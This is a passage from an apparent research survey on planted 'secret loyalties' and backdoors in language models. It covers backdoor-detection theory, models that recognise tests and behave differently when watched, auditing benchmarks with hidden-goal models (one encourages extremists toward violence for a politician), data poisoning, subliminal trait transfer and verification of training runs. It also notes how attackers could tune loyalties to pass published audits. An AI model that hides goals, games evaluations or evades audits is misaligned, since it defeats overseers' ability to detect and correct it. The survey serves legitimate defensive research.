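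A defender can also examine each input as it arrives, since the trigger has to reach the model at some point. The defender then doesn't need to guess the trigger in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. The attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a model so that it behaves differently on that input and almost nowhere else. The defender is given either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

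With unlimited computing power, the defender can win this game if the altered behaviour is rare enough relative to the complexity of the models involved. With realistic computing power, the defender can still win for models simple enough that an efficient algorithm could learn them from examples, but loses for a very broad class of programs, again under cryptographic assumptions. The random choice of trigger is essential, because an attacker who could pick the trigger, as a real one would, could too easily plant something undetectable.

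Kaneko's reply concerns how backdoors get into models. Many attackers can't edit the weights and can only slip in training examples, some with the trigger and a bad answer, others with no trigger and a normal answer. The backdoor works only if training extracts the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many examples can run the same training and extract the same rule. An attacker limited to this route can therefore only plant a rule that the defender can reconstruct. Kaneko's experiments on four language models were consistent with this. When a simple secret defined the trigger, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together, and when the secret was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

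This result helps only a defender who has already caught the backdoor in action, because it requires examples of the trigger at work. Kaneko says explicitly that it covers reconstructing a known backdoor, not noticing an unknown one. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who can edit the weights directly, as a developer's own staff could.

The theorem that some backdoors escape every efficient test covers the worst case and describes most attacks poorly. It doesn't show that a given intelligence service or rogue engineer could build such a backdoor into a large language model, or that they would leave no traces elsewhere, such as in the training data or in colleagues' memories.

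### Models that recognise a test

The discussion so far covers only models that don't adapt to being tested. If a model can tell a test from real use, testers sample its behavior only in situations that look like tests, and running more tests doesn't help. Nobody would need to choose a secret trigger for a loyalty, because the model could behave well whenever it suspected a test.

Current models can often tell tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models which of 746 conversations were tests and which were real. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models showed almost no such awareness until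 recently, but had nearly caught up with American ones by June 2026.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that ability unasked, and the evidence on this is mixed. peralice's blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) describes a quick experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the setting was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected its predecessor (57% against 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single setting.

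*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that all six models it examined behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Models behaved more safely if the stated purpose was right and less safely if it was wrong. A tester therefore can't just assume that models behave better in tests than in real use and discount the results accordingly.

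Anthropic looks inside the model for signs that it thinks it is being tested. Its investigators judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and let that affect a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the company's own report on the model, and argues that the report gives little information about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

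The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often or only mention them less often, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case and reports that the evaluator declined because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The paper also cites an experiment that suggests a partial remedy. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outsiders can do this only with white-box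 access.

### Proof and assurance

Proof would mean establishing that no hidden influence exists anywhere in a model. Assurance is well-founded confidence that is strong enough to act on but could be wrong. Other fields, including some in which mistakes kill people, have long accepted assurance in place of proof.

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be so improbable that engineers usually work to a figure of one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this by flying would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. So regulators combine a modest amount of test flying with design analysis, backup systems, manufacturing controls and accident investigation. They have the advantage of dealing mainly with chance failures, such as metal fatigue, which occur whether or not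 an inspector is present.

Financial auditors face a problem closer to that of a secret loyalty, because the people they audit may be hiding something. They examine a sample of transactions and give "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning high but not absolute confidence. Because a sample alone would be weak protection against a fraudster who could predict it, auditors choose it themselves, demand the records behind the figures, and ask banks and customers to confirm balances directly. They still miss frauds, especially when several managers collude.

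Arms inspectors can't search an entire country for a hidden missile. Governments have relied on data exchanges, satellites and short-notice inspections, and have asked whether these would reveal a significant violation early enough to respond. That standard can work between states with thousands of warheads, because one hidden missile changes little. It is harder to apply to AI, because a hidden loyalty in one model is present in every copy and could reach every customer. To get a similar margin for error, a developer or government would have to limit what any one model may do without a human or another system checking its work.

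## How well auditors find loyalties planted on purpose

How much confidence a clean audit deserves depends on how often audits miss hidden behaviours. We can't measure this on commercial models, because nobody knows which of them, if any, have hidden behaviours. Researchers therefore train a hidden behaviour into a model of their own, ask auditors who don't know what it is to examine the model, and count how often the auditors find it.

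### Four teams and one hidden goal

Marks and colleagues ran an influential early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers and has biases the first model can exploit. The researchers trained a model to exploit such biases and not to reveal that it was doing so. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a model from this kind of test, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that puts chocolate into every recipe and asks for tips.

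*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different degrees of access looked for a model's hidden goal, and three found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes that tools for reading the model's internal activity could recover the goal, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 30% and 95%, and all four teams examined the same model. That model had dozens of odd habits, any of which could have given a team a clue. A loyalty that appears only in rare situations offers far fewer clues. In a similar game run by the UK AI Security Institute, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were concealing some of their abilities.

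### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They gave it 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours trained into them. These behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

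The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model it was investigating in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. At the end of each audit it listed ten guesses, and another model decided whether any matched the hidden behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

With chat alone, the auditing agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a helper model to write up to a hundred varied text fragments, which the suspect model then continues outside the usual chat format. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also used a helper. One had the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other supplied the first words of the suspect model's answer. When the agent had to apply the same three techniques without a helper, it did no better than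 with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. The researchers also tried five white-box tools, which use that access, but none did as well overall. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did almost four points worse with them than with chat alone.

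Often the tools found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected answers into its code. A white-box tool detected internal activity related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool, meant to make the models more honest, made them admit to faults they didn't have. The agent spent its time on these false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of audits.

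White-box access clearly helped in some cases. With chat alone, the agent recognised one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. One white-box tool raised this to 8 and another to 14, though two black-box tools reached 15. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model that others have long since overtaken, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of tools may matter less as agents improve.

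Audit success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. For the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against confession, the figure was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. An attacker would presumably want a model like those in the hardest group, so the 58.0% average is probably too optimistic for a deliberate loyalty.

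Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they added each behaviour to a finished model in a narrow round of training, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that emerged more gradually. Their main results also come from a single base model with quirks of its own, so the agent could report a genuine problem and get no credit for it. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so there is no false-alarm rate to accompany the 58.0%. A real auditor with ten guesses would still have to find out which of them, if any, was right.

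The benchmark may also be weak evidence about loyalties in particular. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) checked whether smaller versions of the models behaved as described. Six of the 13 screened did not, including the one meant to favour Russia. If a model hardly acts on its loyalty, we learn less from an auditor's failure to notice it.

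### A model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to be loyal to one politician. When a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encourage the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants. In new conversations that met these conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When the conversation was about a different politician, they did so at most 1% of the time.

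The researchers then varied how much the auditor knew, across five levels. At each level they tried five fixed techniques, such as asking the model directly or beginning its answer for it, and collected 30 replies per technique. The table shows the best result from any technique on any of the three models.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
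| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the name of the principal | up to 17% |
| 5 | All of the above | up to 33% |

Even an auditor who knew exactly what kind of user activates the loyalty found nothing without the politician's name. The 17% at level 4 is 5 of 30 replies, from asking the middle-sized model directly. Across all techniques and all three models, only about 5% of replies at that level revealed anything.

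Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that plays the user in longer conversations. Its scores could not reliably separate the loyal models from untouched ones at the first three levels. At level 5, people reading the transcripts saw loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three loyal models, but also in 70% of conversations with the untouched version of the smallest model. Presumably this weak model went along with extreme users regardless of who stood to benefit. An auditor who had seen only its transcripts would have wrongly concluded that the developer had planted a loyalty.

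Looking at the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the suspect examples into ordinary conversations in three proportions, took 100 random conversations from each mix, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each one was:

| Share of suspect examples in the data | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, really suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

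Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That's reasonable, but these results rest on 15 flagged conversations. The examples were also blatant, showing an assistant encouraging extremists. The researchers warn that an attacker could prepare data that passes inspection.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* also notes that its samples were small and that the program that judged the replies made mistakes. The loyalty was less reliable in Petri's conversations than in the paper's own test set, so some audits may have failed because there was little to see. A well-resourced attacker might build a more dependable loyalty. The paper tested no white-box methods but concludes that they are probably necessary, along with monitoring the data.

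### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 5% of models are secretly loyal, an invented figure since nobody knows the real one, and that audits never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are loyal. An audit that detects 58% of them catches 29 and misses 21, so 21 of the 971 models that pass, or 2.2%, are loyal. With a detection rate of 17%, about 42 of the roughly 992 models that pass are loyal, or 4.2%.

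If π is the probability of a loyalty before the audit and d is the detection rate, the probability after a clean result is π(1 − d) / (1 − πd). An audit that detects nothing, like the fixed techniques at the first three levels, leaves a 5% probability unchanged. An audit would have to detect about 90% of loyalties to lower it to 0.5%.

Neither detection rate fits this calculation perfectly. The 58% is an average over many kinds of behaviour, most of which aren't loyalties. The 17% is a share of replies, and an audit contains many replies, so an auditor who already suspected the right politician would have more than one chance to find the loyalty. However, models under pressure often invent secrets. Lamerton and Roger's judging program was given the exact loyalty to look for, and a third of the confessions it flagged (35 of 106) were false. An auditor without that information would find it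 harder to tell which confessions were real.

Repeated audits tend to miss the same behaviours, so they help less than independent ones would. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent recognised an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits of the four models that had it, but it rarely noticed the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. If audits were independent, three clean results with a 58% detection rate would lower the probability of a hidden loyalty from 5% to 0.4%. An attacker can also run the published auditing tools before releasing a model, and keep adjusting the loyalty until the model passes.

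False alarms are another problem. If the audit also flags 10% of the models that have no hidden loyalty, it raises 95 false alarms alongside the 29 correct ones. Fewer than one in four flagged models then has a hidden loyalty, so a regulator could hardly ban a model for being flagged.

### Matched controls and the cost of searching

Auditors can reduce false alarms by comparing how the model treats the suspected principal with how it treats similar parties, called matched controls. To check for loyalty to a maker of military radios, they could give the model two bids that differ only in the firm's name. A model that is just gullible or biased toward expensive radios should treat both bids alike.

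Lamerton and Roger tested their middle-sized model for loyalty to its real principal, a politician, and to four other politicians. When they knew both the principal and the activating situation, the fixed techniques revealed apparent loyalty in 18% of replies for the real principal and in 4% to 8% for the others. Three of Petri's four scores also distinguished the real principal. When they knew only the principal's name, Petri's scores did not differ meaningfully between the real principal and the others.

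Choosing the controls is difficult. Lamerton and Roger also trained a less selective version of the model, which extended its loyalty to politicians who resembled its principal. It favoured one of them in 9 of 17 conversations and the least similar politician in none of 11. If a control closely resembles the suspected principal, the model may favour both, which hides the loyalty. But with a very different control, a preference may have an ordinary cause, such as one firm making better radios. Using several controls that vary in their similarity to the suspected principal makes both mistakes less likely.

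*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends testing a ranked list of principals in this way, in scenarios where their interests are at stake. In an early attempt from a weekend hackathon in July 2026, *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai* reports that a small model with a planted loyalty denied it when asked. The model then recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for a control company but made excuses for the target company's market power. This is weak evidence, from a quick project on one model, but it shows how such a comparison can expose a double standard that questioning misses.

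Detecting a small bias takes many tests. Suppose a fair model would choose each of two firms half the time. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a shift of δ takes about 4/δ² tests for each firm, which is 400 tests for a shift of ten percentage points and 10,000 for a shift of two points. Twenty tests can reveal only a shift of about 45 points or more, though they may be enough to catch a model doing something it would otherwise almost never do.

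If auditors don't know whom to suspect, they have to repeat the comparison for every plausible principal in every plausible situation. Take 200 principals, 500 activating conditions and 20 runs for each combination:

200 × 500 × 20 = 2,000,000 runs

Each run is a whole conversation, which another model or a person then has to judge. Lamerton and Roger call searching even a moderately broad range of possibilities computationally prohibitive. A large developer could perhaps afford two million conversations, but a university or a small regulator probably couldn't. Looking for ten-point shifts would take 40 million conversations, at 400 per combination. The auditors would also have to repeat the search whenever the developer updated the model.

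Auditors could shorten the search by starting with a few runs per combination and following up only the suspicious ones. But if just 1% of the 100,000 combinations looked suspicious by chance, they would have a thousand false leads. They could also test the right combination and still see nothing. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri conversations, with full knowledge of the loyalty, on each of the three models trained on the diluted data. Two never showed the loyalty, although both had shown it in more than half of the conversations in the researchers' own test set.

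### Do defenders have the advantage?

There is also an optimistic case. Nobody could list in advance all the strange goals an AI might acquire by accident, but a loyalty has to serve someone, and only a limited number of parties have both a reason to plant one and the means to do it. The most worrying, such as hostile governments and the heads of AI companies, might number a few dozen. Adding every employee with access to the training process might bring the list to a thousand or two.

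A short list of principals helps, since the fixed techniques found nothing until the auditor had a name. With 25 principals instead of 200, the search above shrinks from two million runs to 250,000. But the list of activating conditions stays just as long, and in Lamerton and Roger's experiment the name alone was seldom enough. The principal may also be hard to name in a useful way. A model loyal to a government could favour a state-owned supplier, and testers who asked only about the president would miss it.

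Defenders can also compare rival models. Someone who has secretly influenced one company's model has probably not influenced all the others, so a bank or ministry could give the same task to several models and investigate when one disagrees. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from more than one company. Comparison could expose a model that always ranks one firm's radios first. It works less well for political bias, because models nobody has tampered with also differ and because one influence can reach several companies. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models from different companies all leaned towards the Chinese government when answering in Chinese. Comparison also misses a loyalty that stays inactive during the test, and it is less useful if one company's model is so far ahead that no rival can check its work.

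The last supposed advantage is that a single discovery can expose the principal. An employee caught planting a loyalty would lose access and could go to prison, whereas correcting one accidental fault in a model doesn't prevent the next one. This should deter insiders more than states. Banerjee and Aarne's table of possible attackers lists criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider, but only diplomatic repercussions and potential sanctions for a state. A government might accept those in exchange for influence over a model that millions of people use.

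Finding out whom a model favours also doesn't establish who made it do so. A rival might plant a clumsy loyalty to frame the apparent beneficiary, or an admirer might plant one without being asked. The Grok cases show how hard it can be to tell. xAI blamed an unnamed employee for one change, and Grok's searches for Musk's opinions may have been an accident. Investigators would need access logs and training records as well as the model to connect a loyalty to the person who planted it.

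The case for optimism is strongest when auditors already have a suspect, can inspect the developer's records and are looking for a loyalty that affects the model's visible behavior fairly often. It is much weaker when the principal is patient and the model acts for them only rarely.

### Later tools that look inside the model

White-box tools have improved since AuditBench appeared. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned habits. Using it, the AuditBench agent identified 59% of the hidden behaviours. The next best method in their comparison reached 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the lead may be only one percentage point.

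Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to a copy of the model with the hidden goal from the test with four teams. The model's replies revealed 16 of its 52 odd habits, compared with 2 without the add-on, but never the goal behind them. The models from the UK game hid some of their abilities, and ten earlier methods had failed to detect this. With the add-on, 33.0% of their replies reported hidden abilities, but so did 15.8% of replies from comparable models that weren't hiding any. The researchers acknowledge this high rate of false alarms, which is worst when they apply the add-on to the original model from which the others derive.

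The add-on works best on behaviours added after the auditors obtained a reference copy of the model. The model described two behaviours in 22% and 26% of replies when they were new, but in only 8% and 10% when the reference copy already had them. That weakness matters if the developer is the suspect, because a developer that planted a loyalty early would hand over a reference copy that already contained it.

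*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a success rate of about 83% to 91% with an improved method of steering a model's internal activity towards honesty. The original method reached 35% to 39% on the same models. However, these were the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents, which are easier to audit. Anthropic has concluded from AuditBench that white-box tools help mainly on easier targets.

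Whether black-box or white-box access works better also depends on what the model is hiding. Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret. Black-box techniques did best on two and white-box techniques on the third.

Other tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. Anthropic used one on its chocolate-loving model, reasoning that it might reveal information that is in the model but not in its answers. The translations can be wrong, but Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and improved the results on several auditing tasks. They also found that training such a tool for longer can make it worse at some of those tasks.

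Auditors can also watch a model's internal activity while it works. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes, which are simple programs that look for a particular pattern in this activity. On the largest models in two families, most probes scored above 0.90 at recognising sabotage, where guessing would score 0.5. Such a probe might catch a disloyal act as it happens, but it would have little to detect if the audit never activated the loyalty.

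Kane and colleagues may have found a way to detect a hidden behaviour without knowing what activates it. They briefly train a suspect model on overt examples of the behaviour, allowing only a small part of its weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form tends to learn it more readily than one that doesn't.

The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed the behaviour check from an untouched model, even though the examples only resembled the hidden behaviours. It also worked on a fault that nobody had planted, which is that Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When Kane and colleagues let only 5% of the trainable weights change, the model learned this habit 64% as strongly as when all of them could change. It learned neither of two other bad habits, which an earlier search had not found in the model.

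This method could remove the most laborious part of the search for loyalties. Auditors with 200 suspects would need 200 sets of examples, plus controls, but they wouldn't have to try 500 activating conditions for each suspect. They would still have to guess what form the favouritism takes and get permission to retrain a copy of the model. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. They also haven't shown that it works on a loyalty, because they excluded the model meant to favour Russia after it failed their behaviour check.

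## Checking the training data and the training run

Auditors who have only a finished model must guess what someone may have put into it. If they also had a training record, meaning the data, code, settings and saved checkpoints from the model's training, they could look for it there. Lamerton and Roger found suspicious training examples by reading quickly through the data, although questioning the model had failed. But a developer with something to hide could hand over a record that omits the evidence. To support claim B, that it trained the model on these data by these steps, a developer has to show that the recorded training produced the model's weights.

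### Proof of training data

An inspector could in principle repeat the whole training run and compare the results. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The paper proposes a check that needs less computing power, called proof of training data. It builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which suggested that developers keep a transcript of every large training run so that inspectors could enforce rules on AI, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium.

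The developer first commits to the training data by computing a hash of every document, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It then combines the hashes into a seed, which determines the random starting weights and the order of the documents in training. Otherwise, a developer could invent a false history for a real model, for instance one that starts from almost finished weights. Because the seed depends on every document, swapping one changes the starting weights and the order, so the false history would no longer match them.

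During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. The developer then gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints. In their main experiment, Choi and his co-authors trained a small GPT-2 model for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments.

The verifier's cheapest test relies on the model's memory. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the researchers define

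M(d, W) = (average loss of W on unseen documents) − (loss of W on d)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In an honest record, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model has read d, and then slowly declines. If the developer made up a checkpoint, there is no jump, and if it skipped some of the declared documents, the jump is missing for those. The verifier also checks whether the weights moved about as far in each segment as in the neighbouring ones.

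Finally, the verifier re-runs any segments that looked odd and a few others chosen at random. For each one, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, trains on the declared documents in the declared order, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. In the experiments, the tests exposed a record combined from two different runs and another with fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones.

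### What the method costs and misses

The memory tests take about 1.3% of the original computing time (4 × 1% × 1/3). They use 1% of the documents and need about four loss measurements for each, and each measurement takes about a third as much computing time as a training step. With 18 segments, re-running each one adds another 5.6%.

A re-run segment also never matches the checkpoint exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the rounded result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. The verifier therefore has to accept small deviations, and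 minor tampering could pass as one of them.

Undeclared data is the more serious problem. The memory tests can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Re-running a segment of the training revealed undeclared data when the researchers had enlarged that segment by half with similar text, or by 5% with computer code. But the verifier has to choose the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. They also say their method can't yet detect an inserted backdoor or a small direct edit to the weights.

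It doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model learns from rewards for its own answers, and nobody can commit in advance to data that doesn't exist yet. This leaves out much of post-training, where an insider could train a loyalty into the model.

The verifier also sees everything, including the weights and the data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep them safe.

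### What later work has solved

Researchers have made the most progress on rounding. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 1.6 billion parameters whose pre-training anyone can repeat bit for bit, on an Nvidia or Apple chip or an ordinary processor. Their company, Gensyn, rewrote the arithmetic so that every machine adds numbers in the same order. Hardly anyone could repeat all 80,957 training steps alone, but many volunteers could each certify a few. But training ran about five times slower than with standard software, and the team used only a tenth of the text used to train a comparable open model, which scores higher on benchmarks.

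Making a run repeatable only on the same kind of chip slows training much less. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters, though some ways of spreading a model over many chips slow it more. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the software DeepSeek used to train its V4 model is repeatable from end to end, so at least one leading developer has achieved this. A verifier without the same chips may be able to imitate them, since *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduced the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia chips exactly on ordinary processors.

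Once training can be reproduced exactly, re-running a step will reveal even one undeclared document in it. In *SciCheck* (2026), the choice of steps to re-run depends on a random number generated only after the developer has committed to the record, so the developer can't clean up only the steps that the verifier will check.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer's own machines do most of the checking. A program takes a fingerprint of the weights at every step and repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, this lengthened training by at most 19% and detected secretly added data that the tests of Choi and colleagues missed. The method works only if the developer cannot forge the checking program, which runs on the developer's own computers and is protected only by disguising its code.

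Liu and Sharma also spread the added data evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch. If 250 steps contain something undeclared, the probability of catching at least one by re-running 1% of all steps is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If only ten steps do, the probability falls to about 10%, and the verifier would have to re-run a fifth of all steps to raise it to 90%.

Methods for checking a training run without revealing the developer's secrets mostly exist only as designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts Shavit's suggestion that the developer and the verifier agree on a neutral computing cluster that both trust. The developer would publish only hashes. When the verifier picked a segment of the run to check, the actual data and weights would go to the cluster. The cluster would have no outside connection and would release only the verdict.

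Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such a jointly trusted facility "a tall order" for rival states, and they think most of the methods they survey need years of research. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. Several machines from different sources, kept under guard in the developer's own facility, would repeat each calculation and compare results. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes.

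A developer could also train a model on machines that appear in no record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so a verifier can later check whether the declared work accounts for that traffic.

Cryptography might one day make the trusted facility unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large model this way, and instead prove how a fixed model scores on texts the auditor chooses. This doesn't show where the weights came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more hopeful about verifying training, which they would do by checking random samples of the calculation. They estimate that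 a working prototype is about three years away and would slow training by 2% to 10%. However, they list thirteen unsolved problems, and their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or the models made of many specialised parts that several leading developers now use.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that AI companies should track everything that goes into training in a way that no insider can tamper with. Its author suspects that the leading companies don't do this yet and rely on auditing the finished model.

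### Poisoned documents in an honest record

Even if a developer solves all of this and proves claim B, the model may still carry hidden influence from the declared data. An accurate training record for a model trained on Chinese web text would list the scripted news that Waight and colleagues found there as ordinary web pages.

Planting a backdoor may take very little text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed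 percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. That is about one document in 620,000, if all the documents were about as long as the poisoned ones. Lamerton and Roger's check used random samples of 100 conversations from data in which at least 3% of the conversations were suspect. A random sample of 100 documents from the largest model's training data would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of containing a poisoned one.

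Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than loyalty, though, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to make a model serve someone. The researchers did find the same pattern with two other backdoors, one that switches the model from English to German and one that makes it answer harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models.

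### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Inspectors could recognise a poisoned document if they read it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a kind of influence, which they call subliminal learning, that inspectors may miss even when they read the data that carries it. In the basic experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers tell one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train another model, the student, only on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses cats, although its training data never mentions them. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the effect also occurs with computer code and written-out reasoning.

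The effect is most reliable when teacher and student derive from the same original model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits also passed between different models when the teacher had answered a broad range of questions, although a shared original model had earlier seemed necessary.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a teacher model can pass a preference to a student just by scoring the student's answers during training, without writing any of the training text. The researchers detected no transfer when the teacher and student were built on different models. The student can also pick up a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour and found that students sometimes moved more towards a similar colour than towards the teacher's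 own.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the full weights. If that is right, ordinary large-scale training may be much less exposed. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in OpenAI's models, but this doesn't settle whether LoRA is the cause, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes instead that the instruction given to the teacher model shifts that model's internal activity in a fixed direction, and that the student learns to copy the shift.

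Most of these experiments concern animals and colours, not loyalties, although *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that backdoors can be passed on in the same way. The paper also describes a method that auditors could use to identify the trait from the change in the student's weights, without the training data. An earlier method recovers the trait from the data by searching for the instruction that the teacher probably had.

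For claim B, the record therefore has to include both a list of documents and the name of the model that wrote or scored each part of the data. An auditor who distrusts that model will want its training record too.

### The trusting-trust problem

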